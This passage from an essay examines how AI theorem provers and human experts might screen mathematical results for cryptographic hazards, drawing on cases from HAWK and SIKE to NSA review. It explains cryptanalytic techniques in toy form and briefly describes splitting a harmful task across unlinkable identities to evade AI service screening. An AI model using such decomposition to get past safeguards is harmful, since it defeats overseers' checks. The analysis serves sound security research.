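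Applying this to the secret key produces a second, altered key. An attacker knows neither key, but the matrix that turns one into the other satisfies equations whose coefficients all come from the public key. The solutions of those equations form a lattice of 256 dimensions, half as many as the original lattice, and the matrix is one of its shortest vectors. A method that Léo Ducas published in 2023 can find such vectors without searching more than 129 dimensions at once. The matrix supplies the extra symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles then recovers a working key.

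None of the parts threatened HAWK on its own. Ducas's method, applied directly to HAWK's grid, does no better than the attacks the designers had already allowed for. The theorem of van Gent and Pulles needs a symmetry that it doesn't itself provide. Substituting −ζ for ζ is ordinary algebra that number theorists have used for generations, and the new insight was that it leads to a lattice anyone can compute. If a prover had produced only the lemma about that lattice, a screener who hadn't read van Gent and Pulles would have seen a technical statement about two-by-two matrices.

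According to Anthropic, the combination reduced the estimated work needed to recover a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. (The technical paper gives 2⁶² for the older figure.) Straznickas and Weis recovered HAWK-256 keys within a few hours on one 96-core server. For the larger HAWK-512, the work fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations, which is still far too many to carry out. Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public.

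Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. Claude began with an extensive literature review, so it had the older pieces available, while the researcher who ran it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. The decisive idea was nearly missed, because one of the two AI workers exploring it had given up on it before the other made it work.

This combination did some good because HAWK was still under review and nobody relied on it yet. But a cipher in daily use could be broken in the same way, and the paper by van Gent and Pulles would have looked the same if banks had already adopted HAWK.

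### How Google's circuits came out

In the HAWK case nobody knew that the results would combine, whereas Google's researchers did know in their case, but the secret lasted only about two months.

Shor's method lets a large enough quantum computer break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin among other things. Most of the computation is adding points on the curve, and the most demanding part of each addition is multiplying two large numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by a prime. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026), who works on quantum algorithms at Google, reports finding a much more efficient way to add points around the middle of 2025.

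In October 2025, Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, including Gidney, published a related technique for a different purpose in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits*. The paper is about decoded quantum interferometry, a quantum algorithm for certain optimisation problems, such as finding a polynomial that takes permitted values at as many points as possible. The algorithm relies on Euclid's method for finding common factors, which is awkward on a quantum computer. A quantum circuit has to be reversible, so it can't simply discard intermediate results, and storing them takes a lot of memory.

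The technique is to store a short record of the steps and replay it on other numbers. To multiply 5 by 3 and keep the remainder on division by 7, the procedure starts with the pair 7 and 3. If one of the numbers is even, it halves that number. Otherwise, it replaces the larger with half the difference. The pair becomes 3 and 2, then 3 and 1, then 1 and 1, and finally 1 and 0. Undoing these steps from 1 and 0 leads back to 7 and 3. Undoing them from 5 and 0 gives five times as much, 35 and 15, which leave remainders of 0 and 1 on division by 7. Since 15 is 5 × 3, the second remainder, 1, is the answer. Replaying the record therefore does the multiplication, and the numbers stay small if the circuit takes remainders as it goes.

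In March 2026 Google announced how many resources its new elliptic-curve circuits needed. It withheld the circuits themselves and published a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that someone has a solution without revealing it. Gidney writes that the team knew anyone could work out the circuits by reading its earlier papers and putting "two and two together".

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, did so by the start of June. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) credits the October paper with two key ideas: recording Euclid's steps separately and replaying the record to multiply directly. The general plan of the attack was in Google's March paper, and the adding circuits came from other published work, some of it from 2004. Combining these gave roughly Google's announced number of qubits (units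 of quantum memory), but with more Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and the number of these gates is the usual measure of how much computation a circuit needs. Schrottenloher then reduced the gate count by comparing only the leading digits of numbers and by using the special form of the prime in Bitcoin's curve.

The results for adding one point were:

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
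|---|---:|---:|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.69 million (2²¹·³⁶) |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million (2²¹·¹⁹) |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million (2²¹·⁰⁰) |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million (2²⁰·⁸³) |

Schrottenloher's circuits need slightly more memory than Google's but fewer gates. A complete attack takes 28 such additions, or about 72 million gates with some overhead, for the version with fewer qubits. The best earlier published design needed around 200 million gates and about twice as many qubits. No existing quantum computer can run either design.

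Others soon improved on these results. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to improve the circuits. By September, the competition had produced one with 1,162 qubits and about 1.68 million gates, although counting methods differ somewhat. The October paper also contained another version of Euclid's method that uses very little memory. In a later edition, Khattar and colleagues report that another group adapted this version to elliptic curves and reduced the number of qubits to 835.

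The problem here was the order of events, because the multiplication technique was public before Google withheld the circuits. Better detection would not have made much difference. The abstract of the October paper already mentioned that its improvements applied to Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms, so even a keyword filter would have flagged it. But by Gidney's dates, the more efficient point addition already existed when the October paper came out, so someone comparing the manuscript with Google's unpublished work could have seen that publishing the paper would reveal much of that work. A log of past releases should therefore also include results that an organisation has found but not released.

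However, keeping this secret would have meant keeping others, which is why Gidney compares secrets to lies. Elliptic-curve circuits consist of the same adders, multipliers and lookup tables as many other quantum circuits, so to hide the attack, Google would have had to withhold general improvements that people wanted for harmless work.

### What a log can catch

A company that runs a theorem prover can at least keep a cumulative log of its results and check each new one against the entries. Doing this by brute force quickly gets out of hand. A log of 1,000 lemmas contains 499,500 pairs, and the number of triples is

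1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6 = 166,167,000.

Checking every triple of lemmas would take a little over five years at one second each. It would cost $16.6 trillion at $100,000 each, which is roughly what Anthropic spent on the HAWK search. There are also more than 41 billion sets of four lemmas.

Checking new lemmas as they enter the log spreads out the work but doesn't reduce it. Lemma 1,001 forms a new triple with each of the 499,500 pairs already in the log. At one second per triple, checking them takes almost six days, so a prover that produces a lemma a day would leave the screener further behind every week. The screener could instead give a prover the whole log as background and let it choose which lemmas to combine. This avoids listing the triples, but the prover then has 1,000 more choices at each step and will miss most of the combinations.

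Checking only lemmas from the same project is much quicker. If the 1,000 lemmas came from 50 projects with 20 lemmas each, there would be 57,000 triples to check. This might catch a user who builds an attack in stages, but it would have missed the connection at Google, where the multiplication technique came from work on optimisation.

A more promising approach is to record what each result needs and what it supplies. The entry for van Gent and Pulles would list an extra symmetry of HAWK's grid as what the result needs and a faster attack as what it supplies. The screener can then watch for that symmetry. In a log of 1,000 lemmas, comparing what each one needs with what the others supply takes at most a million comparisons. Longer combinations show up as chains of matches.

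Mathematicians often state such conditional results openly. *A Quasi-polynomial Time Algorithm for the Extrapolated Dihedral Coset Problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) cites one that goes back to Oded Regev's work in 2002. Under that result, a fast enough quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem would also solve a problem that much lattice encryption relies on, and so break that encryption. Half of a possible attack has therefore been in print for over twenty years. The 2025 paper presents a faster algorithm for a variant of the dihedral coset problem. A log would flag the paper immediately, and an expert would then have to work out whether the variant is close enough to the version that the encryption depends on.

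The watch list needs pruning, because some kinds of conditional result are too common to be worth listing. Each of the thousands of known NP-complete problems would count as half an attack, and listing them all would cover a large part of computer science. The list also works only if someone describes the missing piece in terms that match the eventual result. Claude's lemma concerned a lattice of matrices, and it took a further argument to match it to "an extra symmetry of HAWK's grid".

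Lean can help with part of the record-keeping, because a program can list every lemma that a Lean proof cites. If the screener later finds that a lemma is dangerous, they can easily trace which results used it. But these records don't connect lemmas that nobody has yet used together, and those are the combinations the screener is worried about.

### Salaries and state secrets

Database designers have long worked on inference control, which limits what users can work out from a series of permitted answers. Like the censor that refuses some medical questions, inference control depends on a record of earlier answers, though some methods only count them.

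Suppose a company's database gives out the total salary of any group of ten people but never an individual salary. To stop users from comparing nearly identical groups, it also requires that no two groups share more than one member. To work out Alice's salary, a user can start with a total that includes her but must then cancel out the other nine salaries. Every other total includes at most one member of that first group, so cancelling all nine takes at least nine more totals, or ten in all. A database that stops after nine answers is therefore safe.

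This guarantee assumes that the user knew nothing at the start. A user who already knows what eight of the colleagues earn may need only two totals, and one who knows all nine needs only the first.

The mathematical equivalent would be to list the steps on a known route to harm and limit how many the company releases. If an attack needs ten unpublished lemmas, for instance, the company might release no more than four. This could work only for attacks that a consequence check has already found. As with the salaries, the safety margin also shrinks with everything that outsiders already know or can prove for themselves.

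The US government has a broader rule. Executive Order 13526 (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items don't, and if that association or relationship meets the order's usual standards for classification. In the HAWK case, the compilation might be a reading list with Ducas's paper, the paper by van Gent and Pulles, and a sentence about replacing ζ with −ζ.

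This rule correctly locates the danger in the connection between the items. A good log of half-finished attacks is therefore itself a dangerous compilation, since a thief could learn from it which pieces exist and which one to look for. A company would need to guard the log more carefully than most of the lemmas in it.

Officials can enforce such a rule on people who have agreed to keep secrets, but outsiders can still combine the same items. In 1979 the government went to court under a different law to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed someone else's letter containing much of the same information. Bomb design is far from pure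 mathematics, but there too, people outside the government had access to enough of the pieces.

### Pieces outside the log

A cumulative log is weak mainly because most of the missing pieces are in the public literature. Academics had published both Ducas's method and the theorem of van Gent and Pulles, so a log of Anthropic's releases would have contained neither. A log at Google would have contained the October technique, but nobody could have learned from it that Schrottenloher was about to combine the technique with other people's adding circuits.

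A new lemma can form a triple with any of the 499,500 pairs in a log of 1,000 lemmas. If mathematicians have published a million theorems, which is probably a low guess, the lemma can also form a triple with any of about 500 billion pairs of those, so the log covers only roughly one pair in a million. Most pairs of theorems are unrelated, but the HAWK attack depended on two published results that the company had not written.

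The obvious remedy is to add the literature to the log. Recent models make this more feasible, since Claude found the relevant papers on HAWK by itself. A screener could ask a model to run a consequence check against the literature, looking for published results that would complete an attack when combined with the new lemma.

However, a library cannot include theorems that have not been proved yet. When van Gent and Pulles published their theorem in June 2025, a screener would have had no paper to match it with, because the symmetry was found about a year later. The screener would have had to keep the theorem on a watch list and compare it with each new result. By the time a match appeared, the screener could only have warned people.

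Rival companies' unpublished results are also missing from the log. If one company holds a conditional theorem and another holds a proof of the condition, each may decide that its own result is safe to release. Sharing their logs would solve this, but the shared log would be more valuable to steal, and companies are unlikely to show each other their best unpublished mathematics. Companies also can't be sure which requests come from the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that a user can split a harmful task into permissible parts and submit them under identities that the service can't connect.

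Even after an attack is complete, it can be hard to tell where its parts came from. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's designers for helping them credit some components of the attack, and say that AI-assisted work makes attribution harder. The designers knew the literature well enough to recognise the older ideas. A screener who relied on the model's account of its sources might have logged those ideas as new, or not logged them at all.

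## Asking experts before publication

Anyone with doubts about a result can ask specialists like HAWK's designers to read it before publication. The United States set up such an arrangement for cryptography in 1981, and it produced some of the few available figures on the outcomes of expert screening in mathematics.

### The NSA's voluntary review

The arrangement grew out of a dispute in 1977. The IEEE, a professional society of engineers, was preparing a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods when it received a letter warning that the talks might violate arms export law. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, identifies the writer as Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member and NSA employee who gave only his home address. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.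 The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, under which he could face two years in prison for describing the invention to anyone but federal agents. The government withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

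The NSA also tried to judge research before it was done. In 1980 it reviewed grant proposals that Ron Rivest and Leonard Adleman, two of the inventors of RSA, had sent to the National Science Foundation. It decided that the probable results would seriously damage national security if published openly. The foundation funded both proposals anyway. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need classifying and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. Outsiders can't easily check the NSA's forecast, because any damage would probably be secret.

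A committee of nine, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel, then worked out a compromise. The committee rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to assess the need for secrecy. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send manuscripts on cryptography to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, but nobody had to submit a paper or obey a request. Davida was the only member to dissent. One of his objections was that basic research is hard to tell apart from knowledge that applies directly to real systems.

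Wallerstein reports that the NSA had handled about 46 papers by 1982, while Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, puts the number at 35. Both say that the agency objected to two, and Wallerstein adds that everyone involved was satisfied with the outcomes. By the start of 1988 researchers had submitted more than 500 papers. At that time the agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher had dropped a paper at its request. In 1989 a spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93% of submissions (Markoff, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, 1989). If that rate applied to the first 500 papers, the NSA objected to about 35 of them.

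These figures show how often the reviewers objected, not how often they were right. Nobody outside the agency can say whether the 35 papers were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through. The reviewers were also looking for strong new ciphers, not just broken ones. *NSA’s Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) describes the agency's two functions as intercepting other people's communications and protecting American ones. A paper on a strong new cipher helps a bank but hinders interception, and Wallerstein puts such papers among the government's main worries. So the reviewers might have flagged the work that a bank would most want published.

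The NSA was also uneasy because journals and the agency received papers simultaneously, so a "blockbuster" with a radical breakthrough might slip through. The LLL paper of 1982 was perhaps the closest to a blockbuster in those years. The NSA's experts might well have understood its importance, but the system invited papers on cryptography, and authors writing about factoring polynomials had no reason to send their work to the agency.

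Wallerstein doubted that the system would suit other fields. In 1982 cryptography had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography itself and could judge it competently, and problem papers were rare. At that rate of publication, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts from October 2026 would represent more than seven years of papers. If three specialists each spent a week on every manuscript, the review would take about 45 person-years.

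### A secrecy order on an identity card

The voluntary system did not change patent law, and in 1987 the Army used that law against a method for proving one's identity. Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, had devised the method, which reveals nothing that would help an impostor later.

A simplified version uses the number 33 again. Alice's secret is 5. She squares it and publishes the result, 25. To identify herself to Bob, she picks a random number, such as 7, squares it to get 49, and sends him the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 16. Bob then tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks for the random number and checks that 7² leaves a remainder of 16. If it lands tails, he asks for the random number times the secret, which is 35 and leaves 2. He then multiplies the two numbers he already has, 16 and 25, to get 400, which leaves 4, and checks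 that this equals 2².

An impostor can prepare for heads or for tails, but not for both, because anyone who had both answers could divide one by the other and get Alice's secret. Bob therefore has a one-half chance of catching an impostor in each round, and an impostor has about one chance in a million of passing 20 rounds. Bob learns nothing he could reuse, since he sees either a random number or the secret disguised by a random number. With a number of realistic size, computing Alice's secret from her published square is as hard as factoring. Landau reports that the full method was about a hundred times faster than schemes based on RSA, fast enough to run on a chip card.

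The inventors applied for an American patent on 9 July 1986. Their application contained the phrase "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to all the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline, the office imposed a secrecy order at the Army's request. The inventors had to warn every American to whom they had disclosed the work that passing it on could lead to prison, and report the name of every foreigner who knew about it. But they had already lectured on it the previous summer in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley. Shamir warned the organisers of a coming conference in New York in a letter that they might have to destroy their copies of the paper.

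After the organisers told colleagues, American computer scientists and a *New York Times* reporter phoned the NSA. Within two days the government rescinded the order, officially because the inventors were not US citizens. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir was convinced it had intervened, and thanked "the NSA guys" when he gave his talk in New York that May.

Nobody consulted the NSA's cryptologists before the order went out, though they knew who the inventors were and that the method was already public. According to the Defense Department, the Army's evaluators would not have asked for the order if they had known this. A reviewer who understands an invention can still give bad advice if they don't know what has already been published. Most such mistakes probably went unnoticed, since few inventors could have turned to the *New York Times* for help. Landau puts new secrecy orders at about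 350 a year and petitions for relief at about 50.

### What IBM left unexplained

Two years later the voluntary system ran into trouble over a paper on fast software encryption by Ralph Merkle, a co-inventor of the knapsack cipher who had since moved to Xerox. Xerox officials told Markoff that the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that it not be published, while the NSA said it had no record of a review. Xerox withheld the paper, but Merkle had already shown it to several colleagues. One of them, unhappy about the restriction, gave a copy to the computer consultant John Gilmore, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites.

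Part of the paper concerned S-boxes, the lookup tables inside many ciphers. The NSA had restricted information about the design of the tables in DES, the official US encryption standard. IBM had developed DES in the 1970s with the agency's advice, and had published the tables but not the reasons for choosing them. IBM had chosen them to resist an attack that the public didn't know about, now called differential cryptanalysis, but many outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them.

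A toy cipher for single digits shows the idea. It adds a secret digit to the message, looks up the result in a public table, and adds a second secret digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The table turns the digits from 0 to 9 into 3, 7, 0, 8, 5, 1, 9, 2, 6 and 4 respectively. An attacker gets someone to encrypt the messages 1 and 4, which come out as 1 and 8. Adding the same secret digit to both messages doesn't change the gap between them, so they were 3 apart when they went into the table and 7 apart when they came out. Only the pair 4 and 7 fits, which the table turns into 5 and 2. (Counting up from 5 and passing from 9 to 0, one reaches 2 in seven steps.) The first secret digit is therefore 3, because it turned 1 into 4, and the second is 6, because it turned 5 into 1. The attacker has found both digits from two messages, without trying all 100 combinations.

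DES scrambles its data 16 times, and an attacker has to guess how a difference between two inputs will change along the way. A bad table makes the change easy to guess. In the toy table, an input difference of 3 becomes an output difference of 1 for four of the ten digits. IBM's designers chose tables in which no such guess succeeds often.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. By 1992 they had extended it to the full DES, but it needed 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) messages chosen by the attacker, too many to be practical. Other ciphers were much weaker against it, including FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company had published in 1987, and a version of one of Merkle's ciphers. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, revealed that the team had known about the attack by 1974. After talking to the NSA, the team had kept its design rules secret because they would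 have exposed the attack.

The people at IBM and the NSA did something close to what a screener of mathematics hopes to do. They saw that a clever reader could work back from rules for filling in a table to an attack that the rules didn't describe. They already knew the attack, so they were checking a document against a known danger, which is less impressive than seeing a new one. Still, this was enough to keep the secret for some sixteen years, while people who knew nothing of the danger designed ciphers like FEAL.

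The same experts apparently missed the next attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It uses approximate equations linking a cipher's input, output and key. It broke DES with about 2⁴³ messages, fewer than the differential attack needed, and the attacker didn't have to choose them. IBM's published design rules include nothing aimed specifically at this attack.

### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

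Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, kept a discovery secret for longer and gained less from it. In the late 1960s James Ellis, an employee, was looking for a way to avoid distributing secret keys. He came across a wartime report from the Bell telephone company that suggested protecting phone calls by having the recipient add noise to the line and then subtract it from what arrived. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller wouldn't need a key.

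By 1970 Ellis had shown that written messages could in principle work the same way, with the receiver publicly supplying everything the sender needed. His argument used imaginary lookup tables far too large to build, so it proved that a method could exist but didn't provide a practical one. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and, by his own account, took about half an hour to think of using the product of two large primes. The result was essentially RSA. His colleague Malcolm Williamson tried to find a mistake in the idea and instead found a version of Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

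Researchers outside GCHQ soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their method in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described RSA in 1977, less than four years after GCHQ had found it. GCHQ didn't disclose its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. For its last twenty years, the secret protected little except the fact that GCHQ had been first. The NSA regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified, according to an internal history declassified in 2009, but could hardly make it secret again once it was published.

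Ellis, Cocks and Williamson were as well placed as anyone to see what public-key encryption was for, because they had been looking for this use of number theory. But GCHQ made little of the discovery at first, partly because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time, and nobody there seems to have foreseen that ordinary people would depend on it to buy things. Knowing the mathematics well didn't let them see how much it would matter, because that depended on cheap computers and a public network that didn't exist yet.

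It's also hard to say why one secret lasted sixteen years and the other four. Diffie and Hellman were working on the same problem GCHQ had solved, because any business with many customers needs to distribute keys. Fewer people outside government had a reason to develop general attacks on ciphers. This suggests asking how many outsiders want to solve a problem before relying on its solution staying secret, though two cases are weak evidence.

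### Two weeks with the lattice papers

In November 2026 Anthropic asked outside cryptographers to judge an attack on specific cryptographic standards before publishing it. It privately showed its lattice results to several cryptographers on 16 November and released the results on 30 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*. The US government also received drafts. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as 21 independent cryptographers, published its assessment on the day of release. The group had appeared only the day before, amid rumours, and only some of its members had seen the results in advance.

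The standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on versions of a problem called learning with errors. Suppose Alice has two secret numbers, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and in all her arithmetic keeps only the remainders after dividing by 17. She publishes equations about them, each with a small deliberate mistake. The value of 2*a* + 7*b* is 41, which leaves 7, but she publishes 8. The value of 6*a* + 5*b* is 43, which leaves 9, but she again publishes 8. An attacker who treats these equations as exact can triple the first, getting 6*a* + 4*b* = 7, and subtract that from the second. This gives *b* = 1 instead of 5, because the procedure tripled one mistake and added the other to it. The attacker can try every pair when there are two unknowns, but with hundreds there are too many combinations to try, and the mistakes grow until they obscure the answer.

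If the coefficients in these equations are all random, the lattice behind the problem is unstructured, and the public key is large. A system with 512 unknowns and 512 equations has 262,144 coefficients. Structured lattices save space because each row in a block can be worked out from the one above it. The numbers shift one place to the right, and the number that wraps around changes sign, so 1, 2, 3, 4 is followed by −4, 1, 2, 3 and then −3, −4, 1, 2. The first row therefore describes the whole block. The smallest version of ML-KEM has four such blocks with rows of 256 numbers each, so 1,024 numbers determine all 262,144 coefficients.

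Anthropic's quantum algorithm attacks certain structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³, and in exponential time if it grows like 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial growth lies in between, at about 2 to the power (log *n*)ᶜ steps for some fixed number *c*, where log *n* is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach *n*.

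Such an algorithm can be both a breakthrough and useless. Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 3. If *n* is 65,536, its logarithm is 16, and 16³ = 4,096, so the new algorithm takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps, vastly fewer than the 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ an exponential one takes. But if *n* is 256, the block size in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, its logarithm is 8, and 8³ = 512, so the new algorithm takes 2⁵¹² steps while the exponential one takes only 2²⁵⁶.

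The real algorithm is also impractical at that size. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports the group's finding that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. If every atom in the observable universe had been a quantum computer performing a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, together they would have completed about 2³⁸⁵ operations. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives a similar number for the qubits the attack would need, and reports that three independent reviewers called the attack completely impractical. Earlier attacks on the same standards are also out of reach, but they need far fewer operations, about 2¹⁴⁰ by common estimates for the smallest version of ML-KEM.

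The group noticed that the way the standards scale also protects them. The attack improves relative to older attacks only as the blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach their higher security levels by using more blocks and keeping the block size at 256. The strongest version of ML-KEM has 16 blocks, compared with four in the smallest. Enlarging the blocks instead would have added much less security against quantum computers than expected.

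### Why the group expects better attacks

The group still expects others to improve the attack soon, but it is unclear whether they can reduce the computation needed to break real systems. Ordinary improvements won't be enough. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, and by 2025 Gidney had reduced this to under a million. That impressive reduction was a factor of about 20, while the lattice attack would have to become at least 2⁸⁶⁰ times faster to catch up with the older attacks.

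Lowering the exponent could reduce the number of steps far more. In the illustration with *n* = 256, lowering *c* from 3 to 2 reduces it from 2⁵¹² to 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a determined government if each step is simple enough. Researchers often prove a new result with whatever exponent makes the argument easiest and improve it later. That may be impossible here, and nobody knows how far the exponent can fall. But the number of steps in the first version of such an attack is a poor guide to how many later versions will need.

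IT-Administrator mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and build on OpenAI's disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The attacks are only slightly faster than exponential. OpenAI had been reasonably confident that the disproof did not affect encryption, yet within about five weeks of its release people had applied its ideas to lattices. The company may have been right about encryption as people use it, but a reviewer should say whether a result only has no effect on today's ciphers or is also of no use to cryptanalysts.

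The group's advice depended on facts outside the papers. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum systems because delay would prolong reliance on systems that "can be broken with far fewer quantum resources" (quoted by thezvi). A reader who knew only that someone had found an attack on the new standards might have decided to keep RSA.

The fortnight's work was manageable partly because the cryptographers knew which standards to worry about, the standards specify every key size, and people had spent years estimating the computing resources that older attacks need. A computer had also checked the proofs, so the reviewers could spend more of their time on the security implications and less on looking for mistakes. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond* that a formally verified proof may not have the implications people attribute to it.

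### Eight days with Chen's paper

Two and a half years earlier, cryptographers had faced a similar claim that no panel had assessed before its release. On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University in Beijing posted a paper with a quantum algorithm for learning with errors. Chen claimed that it ran in polynomial time, which was a stronger claim than Anthropic's, and that it did not need structured lattices. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) calls the episode "a proper scare".

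Readers could quickly settle the immediate implications because Chen had stated them. The algorithm applied only when Alice's deliberate mistakes were very small compared with the number she divides by (17 in the example). The mistakes in ML-KEM, then still a draft standard, are too large for it. Checking whether the algorithm was correct took longer, because it had nine steps and used unfamiliar techniques, such as bell curves whose width is a complex number. On 18 April, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found that the ninth step didn't work. Chen confirmed the error, said there was no known fix, and withdrew the main claim.

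Private review may not have worked better. Anthropic's chosen cryptographers had two weeks, and the public found a subtle mistake in eight days, probably because many able people set aside other work to check the paper. A handful of confidential reviewers might have missed the error, or might have found it and prevented the alarm. The case for private review is that the paper could have been correct and could have applied to keys in use. Attackers and defenders would then have learned of the result at the same time, and the emergency would have begun on the day of publication.

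### Which results will matter

Experts did well in these cases when someone gave them a result and a target. But the people who quickly assessed the lattice attack had not expected it. One reviewer told NPR anonymously that "as a theoretical matter this does come as a surprise". Van Gent and Pulles, who knew HAWK as well as anyone, did not expect another symmetry to be easy to find, but Claude found one about a year later. They were predicting where the field would go next, which is much harder than working out what a theorem implies for a given key size.

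Little research measures how well anyone makes such predictions about mathematics. The nearest evidence for machines is Gangloff's attempt to predict which results other researchers would later cite, which did only a little better than chance. For people, the best comparison may come from machine learning. In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Years later, two of the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, found no correlation between reviewers' quality scores for the accepted papers and the number of citations those papers had received. Citations don't measure harm, and the reviewers weren't trying to predict them. But if specialists can't tell which good papers in their own field other specialists will use, I expect them to do worse at guessing which ones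 criminals will use.

Adding reviewers would widen the range of expertise but make a leak more likely. Merkle's paper got out through a single colleague. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of revealing something, a panel of 21 keeps the secret about 65% of the time.

A company also has to choose the experts, and in doing so it guesses what the result could be used for. Anthropic sent papers on lattices to people who work on lattices. An editor who wanted a safety opinion on the LLL paper when it arrived in July 1982 would probably have asked an algebraist, who would have had no reason to think about knapsacks. Shamir would have been a much better choice, but the editor would have had to know about his attack to realize that. An editor can instead send each doubtful manuscript to a few people who know the systems under threat, whatever the manuscript's field, and ask them a narrow question,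 such as whether it speeds up any step in the attacks they already know. They would still miss new kinds of attack, but anyone who had followed Shamir's work that April would have known which step to check against the LLL paper.

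## What a finding of no hazard is worth

Most results that go through filters, searches and expert reviews will be cleared, meaning that nobody found a hazard. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how often the same review would clear a dangerous result. In 1997 the mathematician Ernst Kani published a theorem that would have passed any review at the time. In 2022 Castryck and Decru used it in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* to break SIKE, an encryption system that NIST was considering as a defence against quantum computers.

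### Gluing curves together

If coordinates can be complex numbers, the points of an elliptic curve form the surface of a doughnut. The curve has genus one because a doughnut has one hole. In the 1980s Kani and Gerhard Frey began gluing pairs of these curves into curves of genus two, which look like two doughnuts stuck together, to learn about the original pair from the combined curve. Kani's 1997 paper extended the method to any two elliptic curves. Sometimes the gluing fails and the doughnuts touch only at a single point, and Kani worked out exactly when that happens. Kani told Chagas (2022), in *Mathematics works in serendipitous ways*, "Our problem had nothing to do with cryptography."

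A cautious reviewer might still have checked the theorem, because cryptographers had proposed encryption with elliptic curves in 1985. The obvious question was whether gluing helps an attacker compute discrete logarithms on a curve. As far as anyone knows, it doesn't for the curves in common use, so a finding of no hazard would have been correct. The theorem endangered a system that didn't exist until 2011, and a reviewer in 1997 would have had to invent that system to see the danger.

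### Secret walks

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed that system, SIDH, as a form of Diffie-Hellman that would resist quantum computers. It uses isogenies, which are maps from one elliptic curve to another that preserve addition of points. The degree of an isogeny is the number of points it sends to each point of the second curve.

Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes the method as a pair of secret walks. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. Each step of Alice's walk is an isogeny of degree 2, and each step of Bob's is an isogeny of degree 3. They keep their routes secret but publish the curves they reach. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's final curve, and both arrive at the same place, which gives them a shared key. In the smallest version of SIKE, which is based on SIDH, Alice takes 216 steps and Bob takes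 137, so Bob has 3¹³⁷ (about 2 × 10⁶⁵) walks to choose from.

Alice's directions make sense only on the starting curve, so Bob helps her translate them by also publishing where his walk takes two particular points. She does the same for him. An attacker can see these points too, but the best general attack did not use them. It searched for a path between the two public curves, which takes about 2¹⁰⁸ steps for the smallest version of SIKE.

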